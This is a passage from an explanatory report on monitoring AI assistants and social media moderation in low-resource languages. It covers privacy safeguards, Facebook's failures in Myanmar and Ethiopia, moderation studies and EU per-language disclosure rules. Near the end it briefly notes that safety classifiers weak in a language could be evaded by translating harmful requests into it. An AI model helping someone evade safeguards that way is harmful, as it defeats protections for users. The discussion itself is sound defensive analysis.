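The argument against strict privacy rules is stronger for internal monitoring than for publication. A company can fix mistakes in a small language without publishing anything about its speakers, but only if its staff are allowed to look for those mistakes. If the company publishes nothing, though, outsiders have to trust that it looked for them.

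### Safer ways to monitor small groups

When a company does not publish results for a group, it can still let a few vetted staff or researchers study that group. The public does not see the information, but the reviewers do. In a language with 60,000 speakers, a reviewer who can read a conversation might know the person who wrote it, even after software has removed the names. Choosing a reviewer from another region would reduce that risk. The researchers in Anthropic's pilot saw only summaries, which protects users better, but nobody could find the wrong hour in the hospital letter from a summary. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not yet decided how far it can expand the programme.

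Combining small groups into broader categories protects their privacy but makes it harder to find problems that affect only one group. Suppose ten related languages each supply 50 conversations, and the assistant fails in 10% of conversations in one language and 1% in each of the others. The combined failure rate is 1.9%. Readers might notice that this is nearly twice the normal 1%, but they could not tell which language was responsible, so the figure would do little to help the speakers who get the bad answers.

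Combining data from a longer period allows a report to keep naming the language. If the language supplies 50 conversations to each study, four studies together would have 200. This protects people only if new users keep arriving. If the same 30 people write every month, the extra conversations don't enlarge the group each person is hidden in. Anthropic now draws a separate random sample from a different period for each study, which makes it hard to identify someone by comparing studies. The company says it would reconsider this risk if it allowed research that follows usage over time.

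For publication, a single failure rate with added noise is a better compromise. Suppose reviewers read 500 conversations in a language, each from a different account, and find ten failures. With differential privacy at ε = 1, the noise would change that count by three or less about 95% of the time, so the published rate would usually be between 1.4% and 2.6%. Sampling error already leaves a margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way, and the noise widens it by only about 10%. Because the company chose the number 500 in advance, it can publish that number exactly without revealing how many people use the language. Using an exact number also avoids the error that distorted the death rates in Massachusetts.

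The method depends on limiting how much each person contributes. If one account could supply ten conversations, the noise would have to be ten times as large and would hide the ten failures. The privacy guarantee also weakens with every release. Someone whose conversations were in all 12 monthly samples would have a total ε of 12 instead of 1.

A general failure rate describes the assistant's performance without revealing what speakers asked. A count of harmful requests that the assistant answered, however, would reveal that some speakers had made them. A general rate also doesn't show what went wrong, so speakers could not learn from it that they should check appointment times. The company could warn them with an example from a test prompt, which would not expose any user's conversation.

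Communities can also help decide what a company publishes about them. Before the 2020 census, the U.S. Census Bureau consulted tribal leaders about how their citizens identify themselves, then published figures for individual tribes instead of broader groupings. Speakers of a small language might want a company to publish how often its AI fails in their language and keep the subjects of their medical questions private. But consent from a community's leaders does not protect every member. A congregation's leaders might welcome a report on what members ask an assistant, even if it could expose someone who had asked how to leave.

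## What content moderation shows about neglected languages

Social media has a longer and more visible record than AI assistants. ChatGPT has been public only since November 2022, and outsiders rarely see what assistants write to speakers of small languages. Companies such as Facebook have moderated content for many years, finding posts that break their rules and removing them or limiting their spread. Like AI companies, they rely on automated classifiers and relatively few human reviewers. Journalists, UN investigators and researchers have documented what happened where neither worked well in the local language.

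### Facebook in Myanmar before 2018

In 2012, about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The government opened the phone market to foreign companies the next year. The price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Facebook had 7.3 million active users there in 2015 and 18 million in 2018. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Reuters, 2018) traced how the company monitored what these users wrote.

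BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit consultancy, reports that local groups in Myanmar had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. Much of the abuse targeted the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In November 2013, Aela Callan, a filmmaker studying online hate speech in the country, met Facebook's vice president of communications and public policy. He put her in touch with staff who worked on internet access and civil society relations, but she said none of them "could deal with the actual problem".

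In 2014, the researcher Matt Schissler sent Facebook examples, including a page whose Burmese name called for the genocide of Muslims. Facebook removed that page. In July, a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in riots in Mandalay. The government briefly blocked Facebook and later began reporting false stories to it. Chris Tun, a consultant who put the two in touch, said the company couldn't deal with Burmese text: "We had to translate it into English for them." Schissler and David Madden, who founded a technology hub in Yangon, each gave a talk on the problem at Facebook's headquarters in 2015.

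In 2014, Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and there were about four by the end of that year, or one for every 1.8 million users in Myanmar. Other posts from the country went to English-speaking reviewers in Manila. One of them recalled telling Facebook "I don't know the language" when a possible case of hate speech came up. By June 2018, a contracting firm in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing content from Myanmar, or one for every 300,000 users.

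Reviewers mostly worked through posts that users had reported, but the reporting form was at first in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. Activists once reported a photo of an aid worker posted with a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photo did not break its rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activists had reported the photo and not the comment above it. Facebook eventually took the post down, but people had shared it 229 times.

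The software had trouble with Burmese too. Most of the world stores text in Unicode, a standard that gives every character its own number. Most people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, which gave some of those numbers to different Burmese characters, so software built for Unicode misread the text. Warofka (2018), writing for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, explained that Zawgyi made it harder to detect bad content automatically and harder for users to report it. The use of Zawgyi also meant less support for the country's other languages. Facebook's translation feature turned a Burmese post that urged people to kill every member of the minority into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech.

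Myanmar had 18 million of Facebook's 2.2 billion users, or about 0.8%. That is 40 times the share of a language with 0.02% of an assistant's traffic. If people in Myanmar posted as often as everyone else, a random sample of a million posts would have included about 8,000 of theirs, so small samples cannot explain why Facebook missed so much. The company employed too few people who could read Burmese, and it was slow to act on warnings from people who could.

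### The findings of 2018

In August 2017, after Rohingya insurgents attacked police stations, Myanmar's army began a crackdown that drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. In spring 2018, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview that the company's systems had detected and removed inflammatory messages in September 2017. Six groups in Myanmar replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." Zuckerberg apologised. In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims in Myanmar still on Facebook, some six years old.

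The same year, the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar told the UN Human Rights Council that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective", though it had improved in recent months. The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in the country, which were needed to judge the company's response. The mission's staff had tried Facebook's reporting system themselves. The Intercept (2018) reported that Facebook had five times dismissed UN complaints about calls for the murder of a human rights worker.

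BSR interviewed about 60 people with a stake in the problem, along with Facebook employees. Most thought Facebook's rules were adequate but poorly enforced. Local groups resented how much Facebook depended on their reports, and one interviewee said it felt as if the company had "outsourced the job to us". BSR recommended hiring more people who knew Myanmar and publishing enforcement figures for the country.

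*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, says that news outlets treated BSR's review as a confession. It suggests that this was perhaps partly because Warofka's note presenting the review said that before 2018 Facebook had not been "doing enough" to prevent people from using it to incite violence. The critique calls the review itself "anodyne" and argues that it gives a different picture. BSR also noted that judging how effectively Facebook carried out its policies was outside the scope of its work. The review is therefore better evidence of what people in Myanmar experienced than of how much hate speech Facebook missed.

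Neither the UN mission nor BSR measured how much violence the posts caused, and the mission called for an independent investigation of that question. A separate UN body later examined 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. It concluded that coordinated hate campaigns were part of a broader strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya before and during the crackdown.

### Tests of Facebook's repairs

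By November 2018, Facebook had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages and had begun to publish figures for the country. Warofka reported that the company acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech there between July and September 2018. Facebook had found 63% of these before any user reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017.

That percentage leaves out hateful items that neither Facebook nor its users found. Facebook identified about 40,000 of the 64,000 items itself. If Myanmar's users had posted 80,000 hateful items that quarter, Facebook would have identified half of them, but if they had posted 800,000, it would have identified only 5%. The published figure would be 63% in both cases. The figure could also rise without any improvement in Facebook's detection, because users gave up on reporting. If Facebook still found 40,000 items but users reported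 only 5,000 others, the figure would be 89%.

After Facebook promised to get better at detecting hate speech in Burmese, the campaign group Global Witness tested its detection by submitting eight advertisements containing real, explicit examples of hate speech against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight. The sample is small, but if Facebook rejected even half of such advertisements, the chance of it approving eight in a row would be only 0.4%.

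Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes a larger test, run from August 2025 to July 2026. The group identified 232 Facebook posts that it considered serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. It watched each post for a month, then reported those still online and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts gone | Posts still on Facebook |
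|---|---|---|
| After one month, before the group reported any | 132 (57%) | 100 (43%) |
| After the group's reports | 135 (58%) | 97 (42%) |
| After its appeals | 148 (64%) | 84 (36%) |

Facebook accepted three of the 100 reports, rejected 89 and never decided the other eight. Most of the rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and most rejected appeals were turned down after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook closed some cases automatically when they reached a deadline, but it could not rule out other explanations, such as batch processing.

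The 232 posts are not a representative sample. Facebook may have deleted many others within hours, before the group could find them, which would make its moderation look worse than it was. Users may also have deleted some of the 132 posts themselves, which would make it look better. The group left out the most dangerous posts because it reported those immediately. The 3% acceptance rate applies only to posts that had already stayed up for a month, so reports on new posts might succeed more often. Even so, the test shows a large improvement on the years when Facebook had one or two people who could read Burmese. It also shows that a local organisation with expert knowledge had little success with the ordinary reporting form.

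### Ethiopia and the court cases

During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022, people used Facebook to identify and threaten members of other ethnic groups. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the case of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Bahir Dar. A viral post identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the party fighting the government. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post against him, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

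His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that the company did nothing. If so, Facebook had been warned by someone who understood the posts and the danger, as it had been in Myanmar, so the failure was not one of detection.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked a large collection of the company's internal documents in 2021. According to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, she told the US Congress that "Facebook is fueling ethnic violence in Ethiopia's civil war" and argued that the documents showed the company had done little to stop it. Researchers have been able to read the documents on a public website since October 2023.

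Meareg sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Kenya in December 2022. He filed the case with Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty International researcher who had received death threats on Facebook, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan human rights group. They want Meta to limit the spread of hateful posts and to hire enough moderators who know the region's languages and cultures. Fortune (2022) reported that they also want about $2 billion in restitution, though other accounts give different sums.

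Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company that is not registered in Kenya. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2025, as The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) explains. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* adds that Justice Lawrence Mugambi based the court's jurisdiction on the work of moderators in Kenya. The court had still not heard the claims in August 2026, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026). The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November.

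The people who reviewed the posts have also gone to court. A contractor called Sama ran Meta's first moderation centre in sub-Saharan Africa, in Nairobi. Meta decided to close it in January 2023. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed that case and an earlier one by a former moderator to proceed. In February 2026, a court postponed a ruling in two moderators' cases, which delayed the trial, as Capital News reported in *Kenya* (2026).

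Two women have sued Meta in the United States over the destruction of their villages during the Rohingya genocide, alleging that Facebook's algorithms contributed to it. They have asked the full Ninth Circuit appeals court to rehear their case, and Meta opposes the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. That dispute is over Section 230, a law that limits companies' liability for what their users post. The rulings in these cases have mostly been about whether the plaintiffs can sue Meta at all, so they provide little evidence yet of how well the company monitored any language.

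### A study of four languages

Myanmar and Ethiopia are extreme cases that drew attention because people died. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington, studied more ordinary experiences over 18 months for *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025). The study covered Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili in Kenya and Tanzania, Tamil in India and Sri Lanka, and Quechua in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia. All four are low-resource, though each has at least ten million speakers. The team interviewed 69 people, including moderators and company staff, held discussions with 39 language technology specialists and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

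| Language | People surveyed | Said a platform had removed or restricted their posts | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | 82% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22% | 76% |

Many people complained that platforms both took down posts that broke no rules and left abuse online. One person repeatedly reported harassing messages, and the platform did nothing. When they posted screenshots of the messages to show what was happening, the platform removed the screenshots.

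The interviews suggest that many errors occurred because companies often gave reviewers posts in dialects they did not know. A Tunisian might have to judge posts from the Gulf states. Kenyans reviewed most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania, partly because contractors wanted to avoid arranging visas. Quechua is a group of languages, some very different from one another and without settled spelling, yet some large companies expected a few speakers to cover them all. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian site, was an exception because it assigned moderators posts from their own countries.

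Some reviewers never saw the original words. Software translated Tamil posts into English, and "reviewers are not told what the original language was", according to findings quoted in *Lost in Translation* (Iyer, 2025). A reviewer who doesn't know that a sentence is a translation has no reason to suspect that an odd phrase was an insult in the original. One company also used software to translate Quechua into Spanish for review.

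Moderators said they had to decide 700 to 1,000 cases a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each, which is little time to ask a colleague about an unfamiliar word.

The rules caused further errors. Former Quechua moderators said their rules had been written for other cultures and translated from English into Spanish. Some harmful Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators had no clear rule to enforce. Tamil users said platforms ignored caste-based harassment because rules written in the United States did not mention caste. One policy manager at an American company described a "coverage model", in which staff considered adapting enforcement to a particular language only during a crisis or under government pressure.

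TikTok adapted more of its rules to each region. It allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. Local rules can fit a culture better, but they can also silence people who challenge its norms, such as campaigners for women's or gay rights. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they often forgot which rule applied where. Different rules also make countries harder to compare, since one can have more removals simply because more is forbidden there.

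The survey cannot show how common these experiences are among all speakers. Local digital rights organisations distributed it online, and each participant received $10. People who follow such organisations are probably more politically active than most users, and so more likely to have had posts removed. A different organisation recruited for each language, which could explain part of the 35-percentage-point gap between Tamil and Kiswahili. The gap is far larger than chance would produce in samples of this size. Nobody checked whether the removed posts had broken the rules.

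The interviews are useful as evidence of how moderation goes wrong, but not of how often. If a moderator describes reviewing a dialect they don't speak, that is good evidence that it happens.

### Removing too much and too little

A platform over-removes when it takes down posts that break no rule, and under-removes when it leaves up posts that do. It can do both at once in the same language, and the total number of removals reveals neither. Suppose users write 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 500 in each are abusive:

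| | Well-served language | Badly served language |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts removed | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Harmless posts removed | 95 of 9,500 | 380 of 9,500 |
| Total removals | 495 | 480 |
| Share of removals that were correct | 81% | 21% |

A company that compared only the totals would conclude that it treated the two languages alike. If it removed posts more readily in the second language, it would catch more abuse but also delete more harmless posts. Removing fewer posts would have the opposite effect. To reduce both kinds of error, the company needs software that classifies posts in that language more accurately and reviewers who know the language better.

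A low count of detected harm is also ambiguous. It may mean that there is little harm, that the software misses most of it, that users have stopped reporting it, or that the company has changed its rules. Some of the Quechua speakers whom Elswah and colleagues interviewed had noticed that posts in Quechua often went unmoderated, so they used it to write things that a platform would probably remove in Spanish. The company's charts would show few violations in Quechua, although people were choosing it to avoid detection.

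The low figure for Kiswahili is open to the same doubt. Only 22% of the Kiswahili speakers surveyed reported removals, which could mean that platforms made fewer mistakes in Kiswahili or that they enforced their rules less. Kiswahili speakers also reported better results when they complained about other people's posts, which gives some support to the first explanation. But they were about as likely as the other groups to worry about hate speech.

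Users who expect wrongful removals also change how they write. Tamil speakers have put asterisks or spaces inside words, and Arabic speakers have used a watermelon emoji to mean Palestine. These changes protect harmless posts from crude filters, but abusive users can make them too. A classifier trained on older text then detects less abuse each year, even if the amount posted stays the same.

Meta's recent figures show how much a company decision can change the number of removals. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced an approach with "more speech and fewer mistakes", under which automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations. Facebook removed 12.2 million items worldwide for hateful conduct in the second half of 2024 and 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, according to company data cited by Human Rights Myanmar. This drop of about 80% is not evidence that hatred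 on Facebook fell by as much. Some of the missing removals were probably mistakes that Facebook no longer makes, and others were abuse that it now leaves up. Meta publishes these figures only for the whole world, so they do not show how the balance between fewer mistakes and more abuse changed in Burmese.

To measure both wrongful removals and missed violations, speakers of a language would have to review a random sample of removed posts and another of posts that stayed up. EU law now requires the largest platforms to publish how many reviewers they have for each of the EU's official languages. These counts show whether such a check is possible, but not what it would find.

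### How AI assistants differ from platforms

Several of these problems can recur with AI assistants. A developer that writes its list of failures to check for in English may leave out mistakes that English speakers never encounter, as American rules left out caste. A judge using a list that covers medical errors might still not check how a language counts the hours. Translating conversations before review can remove the evidence of a mistake, and one Arabic or Quechua reviewer cannot cover every variety of those languages.

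A change that improves average performance worldwide can worsen it in one language. Suppose a developer makes its safety classifier less sensitive because it raises too many false alarms in English. In a language where the classifier already misses most harmful conversations, it may now miss nearly all of them. The developer can detect this problem by testing the change in each language before introducing it.

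The Myanmar case is also a reason not to divide reviewers among languages by traffic alone. BSR suggested that Facebook consider how severe the risks were in a country and how dominant the company was there. An AI company could use similar criteria to reserve places in an audit, giving more to languages spoken in a war zone or languages in which a health service relies on its model.

The comparison has limits, however, because posts and conversations differ in who writes them and who sees them.

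| | Social media platform | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the harmful text | Users | Mostly the developer's model |
| Who can notice it | Anyone who sees the post | Usually only the user and the developer |
| How outsiders can check | Search for posts and report them | Send their own prompts and read the replies |
| Result of too much caution | Users lose their own words | Users get refusals or less help |
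| Result of fixing the cause | Moderators handle later posts better | The model gives better answers to later users |

Outsiders cannot see people's private conversations with an AI assistant. In Myanmar, activists, journalists and officials could see the Facebook posts and complain about them, though Facebook was slow to respond. When an assistant gave a woman the wrong hour for her operation, nobody else saw the conversation, and she did not notice the error. An outside group could not repeat the 2026 study in Myanmar with an assistant's conversations, because it would have no way to find them. Monitoring of assistants in small languages therefore lacks outside observers, who contributed most to exposing Facebook's failures.

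Any outsider with an account can still test an assistant directly by asking it the same question a hundred times, whereas Global Witness had to submit advertisements to find out what Facebook would approve. However, test prompts cannot show how often users encounter a failure.

A social media post can reach thousands of people and turn them against one man, as happened to Meareg Amare. An assistant's reply usually reaches one person, but the model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. A user can also have an assistant write abusive posts and then publish them on a platform, where other people see them without knowing that an assistant wrote them.

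AI developers' greatest advantage is that they control their models' answers. Facebook's users wrote the posts about the Rohingya, and its moderators had to judge each new post as it appeared and weigh every removal against someone's freedom to speak. Correcting a model's wrong answer does not restrict anyone's speech, although making the model refuse more often may deny people help they need. A developer can test its model in a language before release, retrain it, or give it written instructions about how speakers count the hours. If the developer runs the model itself, one correction can reach every later user. Organisations that have downloaded the model's weights have to install the correction themselves.

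## What companies disclose language by language

People outside a company cannot read its users' private chats, so they have to judge how well it monitors conversations in a small language mostly from what it publishes. The European Union requires large social media platforms to publish some figures for each official EU language. These figures are the closest existing model for what AI developers could disclose, but they have serious gaps.

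### The duty in EU law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, has its strictest rules for "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42(2), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires these platforms to report how many people moderate content in each applicable official language of the member states. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications and language skills, and give "indicators of accuracy" for their automated moderation in each language. The reports are due at least every six months.

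At first, each company chose its own format. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates, which have applied since July 2025, and the first reports to use them came out in February 2026. Platforms now count a moderator as competent in a language if the moderator understands it at level B2, the fourth of six levels on a common European scale. For automated moderation, platforms report accuracy (the share of all decisions that were correct), precision (the share of removals that were correct), and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught).

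### Moderators for each language

Early reports showed large differences between languages. X listed 2,294 moderators for the EU in its first report, in 2023, but fewer than 10% of them mainly spoke a language other than English, according to the Daily Dot. TikTok had 6,354 in the first half of 2024, and Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that none of them were dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

The table compares some of these figures with the approximate populations of the EU countries where each language is dominant. Population is a crude substitute for the number of users, because many residents don't use X or TikTok.

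| Platform and year | Language | Moderators | Population | People per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2023 | German | 81 | 92 million | 1.1 million |
| X, 2023 | French | 52 | 68 million | 1.3 million |
| X, 2023 | Spanish | 20 | 48 million | 2.4 million |
| X, 2023 | Italian | 2 | 59 million | 30 million |
| TikTok, 2024 | Croatian | 8 | 3.9 million | 490,000 |
| TikTok, 2024 | Estonian | 6 | 1.4 million | 230,000 |
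| TikTok, 2024 | Maltese | 0 | 0.6 million | no moderators |

Small languages did not always have the fewest moderators per person. TikTok's six Estonian-speaking moderators each served far fewer people than X's two Italian-speaking moderators. But keeping one person on duty day and night takes more than four full-time workers, so a team of six usually has only one or two people working at a time.

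*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* uses a better comparison, between the number of moderators and the amount of content users post in each language. It found that YouTube and Meta had moderators for many languages, while millions of EU users of smaller platforms, including X, posted in languages that had no moderators. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content, even though each has hundreds of millions of speakers.

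TikTok's total has since fallen to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, or about one moderator for every 51,000 of its 189 million EU users, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). That is 41% below the 2024 figure. A change in counting may explain part of the drop, because the new templates require totals in full-time equivalents. The total doesn't show which languages lost moderators.

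### Why headcounts mislead

Platforms count a moderator who knows several languages once for each language. A platform with ten moderators who all understand Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian will report ten for each language, although each language gets the equivalent of only about three full-time moderators if the moderators divide their time evenly. TikTok's eight Croatian moderators also covered Serbian. Including Serbia's population of about 6.6 million raises the number of people per moderator from 490,000 to 1.3 million.

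X's 2023 figures could have the opposite problem, because X counted moderators by their main language. Someone who mainly spoke English but could also review Italian posts would not have appeared under Italian.

Companies also share moderators between services. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) explains that Facebook and Instagram use the same moderation staff, so adding their figures together could count people twice. In its report for the first half of 2025, Meta (2025) said it could not always provide figures for Facebook alone. The templates separate employees from contractors in the overall total but combine them in the figures for each language, so readers cannot tell whether a small language depends entirely on a contractor.

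The B2 threshold is another weakness, because someone at that level can follow a news article but may miss a coded insult or a threat in dialect. The interviews with Quechua and Arabic moderators also showed that one language label can cover varieties that a given reviewer does not understand.

Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review. For a small language, the quality of the moderation software may therefore matter more than the number of moderators.

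### Accuracy figures that are hard to compare

Trujillo and colleagues examined the first standardised reports from eight platforms, covering the second half of 2025. The templates require accuracy, precision and recall for all 24 official EU languages, but most of the platforms did not provide them.

| Platform | Breakdown | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | All 24 languages | 96% | 52% |
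| Instagram | All 24 languages | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | By country | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | By country | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | By country | 86% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 96% | 93% |

LinkedIn's entry is uncertain because Trujillo and colleagues say in one passage that it reported 22 languages and in another that it reported by country. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. Figures reported by country, like Anthropic's, mix languages, so a figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German.

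Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, even though its recall was only 52%. Both figures can be correct because most posts break no rules. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, and the software removes 542 posts, 520 of them correctly. It misses 480 and wrongly removes 22, so 99.95% of its decisions are correct. Software that removed nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Recall is therefore much more useful for judging whether a platform neglects a language.

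Recall is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the company has to estimate how many rule-breaking posts it left up. If it counts only the violations that users reported or moderators found, its recall will look too high. The gap between X's 98.7% and Facebook's 52% may therefore be due more to measurement methods than to software. YouTube's figures are even harder to interpret, since it reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements.

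The rules require platforms to describe how they calculated their indicators, as *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out. But the table of results has no column for the number of posts behind each figure. If a platform measured a recall of 52% in Maltese from 50 rule-breaking posts, the true figure could be from about 38% to 66%. The same result from 5,000 posts would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Readers need the sample size to know whether recall in Maltese differs from recall in German.

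Outsiders can check some of the other totals against a public EU database in which platforms record individual moderation decisions. LinkedIn reported taking 4.01 million actions on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but the database contained only 0.15 million. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which figure was more accurate. Researchers also cannot use the database to recalculate recall, because it contains details of the decisions but not the posts, and it has no record of violations that a platform missed.

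Another field in the template comes closer to measuring what users experience. It is for the level of exposure to illegal or forbidden content, such as its share of all views. A platform can fill it in with one figure for the whole service, so high exposure in a small language can again be diluted in the total.

### Languages outside the rule

The duty applies only to official EU languages, regardless of need or number of speakers. The list includes Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Catalan, which has around nine million and is official in parts of Spain. Basque and Galician are also missing. Turkish is an official language of Cyprus but not of the EU, so the templates have no row for it.

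The rule also leaves out languages that migrants and minorities use across Europe, including Arabic, Ukrainian, Kurdish and Romani. A policy brief from the College of Europe describes this as a gap between the law's aim and companies' everyday ability to comply. Platforms have to consider how language differences affect the risks of their services, but they report mainly on official languages.

The EU disclosure duty provides almost no information about languages spoken mostly outside Europe. Facebook has to publish how accurately its software moderates Maltese but not Burmese or Amharic, despite the violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia. If a company focused its monitoring on the languages for which EU law requires figures, it would improve moderation in some small languages while leaving much larger ones unchecked.

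The template can also miss failures within an official language. If a post breaks the rules only through its images, platforms leave it out of the language figures. They generally count a post in several languages under the main language of the offending part. That is sensible for moderation, but an AI developer that used a similar rule for conversations could count the hospital letter under English.

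### ChatGPT's new status

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has to meet the additional obligations by January 2027. The Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* does not include Claude or Gemini in its list of services with published reports.

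The designation probably does not require OpenAI to publish figures by language. Article 42(2) covers very large platforms but not search engines, whereas the duty to publish user numbers for each EU country covers both. In its overview, the Commission says that search engines must report on their moderation teams' linguistic expertise, but it also warns that the overview is not an interpretation of the law, so the wording of Article 42 is a better guide.

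OpenAI already publishes a yearly report under the general rules of the EU Digital Services Act. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the 2025 report covers ChatGPT, the video generator Sora 1 and other services, and cites Articles 15 and 24. Article 15 requires accuracy indicators for automated moderation but does not require them to be broken down by language.

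Even that breakdown would reveal little about ordinary failures, because the Act's accuracy figures measure how well software finds content that is illegal or breaks a company's rules. An assistant that tells a patient the wrong time for an operation has not produced either kind of content. A company could therefore have a perfect moderation score in the patient's language even if its assistant got every appointment wrong.

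The duty to assess risks could be more useful. OpenAI has to examine ChatGPT's possible effects on elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' well-being, among other things, and language can affect all of these. A serious assessment of election risks, for example, would compare English answers about voting with Maltese or Catalan ones. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. They argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

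The public may have to wait for the results. Companies must publish their risk assessments within three months of receiving an independent audit, and audits take place at least once a year. If OpenAI's first audit came a year after its obligations begin, its assessment might not appear until spring 2028.

Vetted researchers may get useful data sooner, because Article 40 lets them request internal data to study systemic risks. For each language, they could ask how often ChatGPT gives wrong voting information or how many conversations OpenAI reviewed. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using this right to study Google's AI search summaries. A researcher would still have to show that the request concerns a systemic risk in the EU, which could be difficult for a mistake that affects only 60,000 people.

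### What AI law requires and developers publish

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Article 53 requires them to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give this to regulators on request. Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to do further testing and report serious incidents. Neither article requires developers to break down results by language. The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, so it cannot require this of every developer.

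Developers also publish system cards, which mostly report tests run on a new model before its release. Separate results for each language are much more useful than an average, which can hide poor results in one language. As the Frontier Model Forum noted in its brief, tests for the most serious dangers are concentrated in English, so developers may have no results to publish for many languages.

A system card with results for every language may still not show how often users encounter failures, because measuring that requires data from deployment. OpenAI's study of 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations measured misbehaviour in real traffic, but an overall rate can still obscure problems in a language with few users.

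Other published figures from deployment are totals for a whole service. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child exploitation reports that the company sent to the US clearing house for such cases between January and June 2026. That total shows that OpenAI's monitoring detects a great deal, but not whether it detects abuse as reliably in Amharic as in English. The data files for Anthropic's Economic Index also have no breakdown by language.

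### Reasons for not publishing

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some results secret. If a developer announced that its safety classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations in English and 30% in Igbo, people with harmful requests could translate them into Igbo. Some Quechua speakers already use Quechua on social media because they know platforms rarely moderate it.

The Digital Services Act lets companies remove passages from the public versions of their risk assessments and audits if those passages would reveal confidential information, create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. Companies must still send the complete reports to regulators and explain what they removed. Under European Commission guidance, they must justify secrecy for specific passages and cannot claim it for a whole risk assessment.

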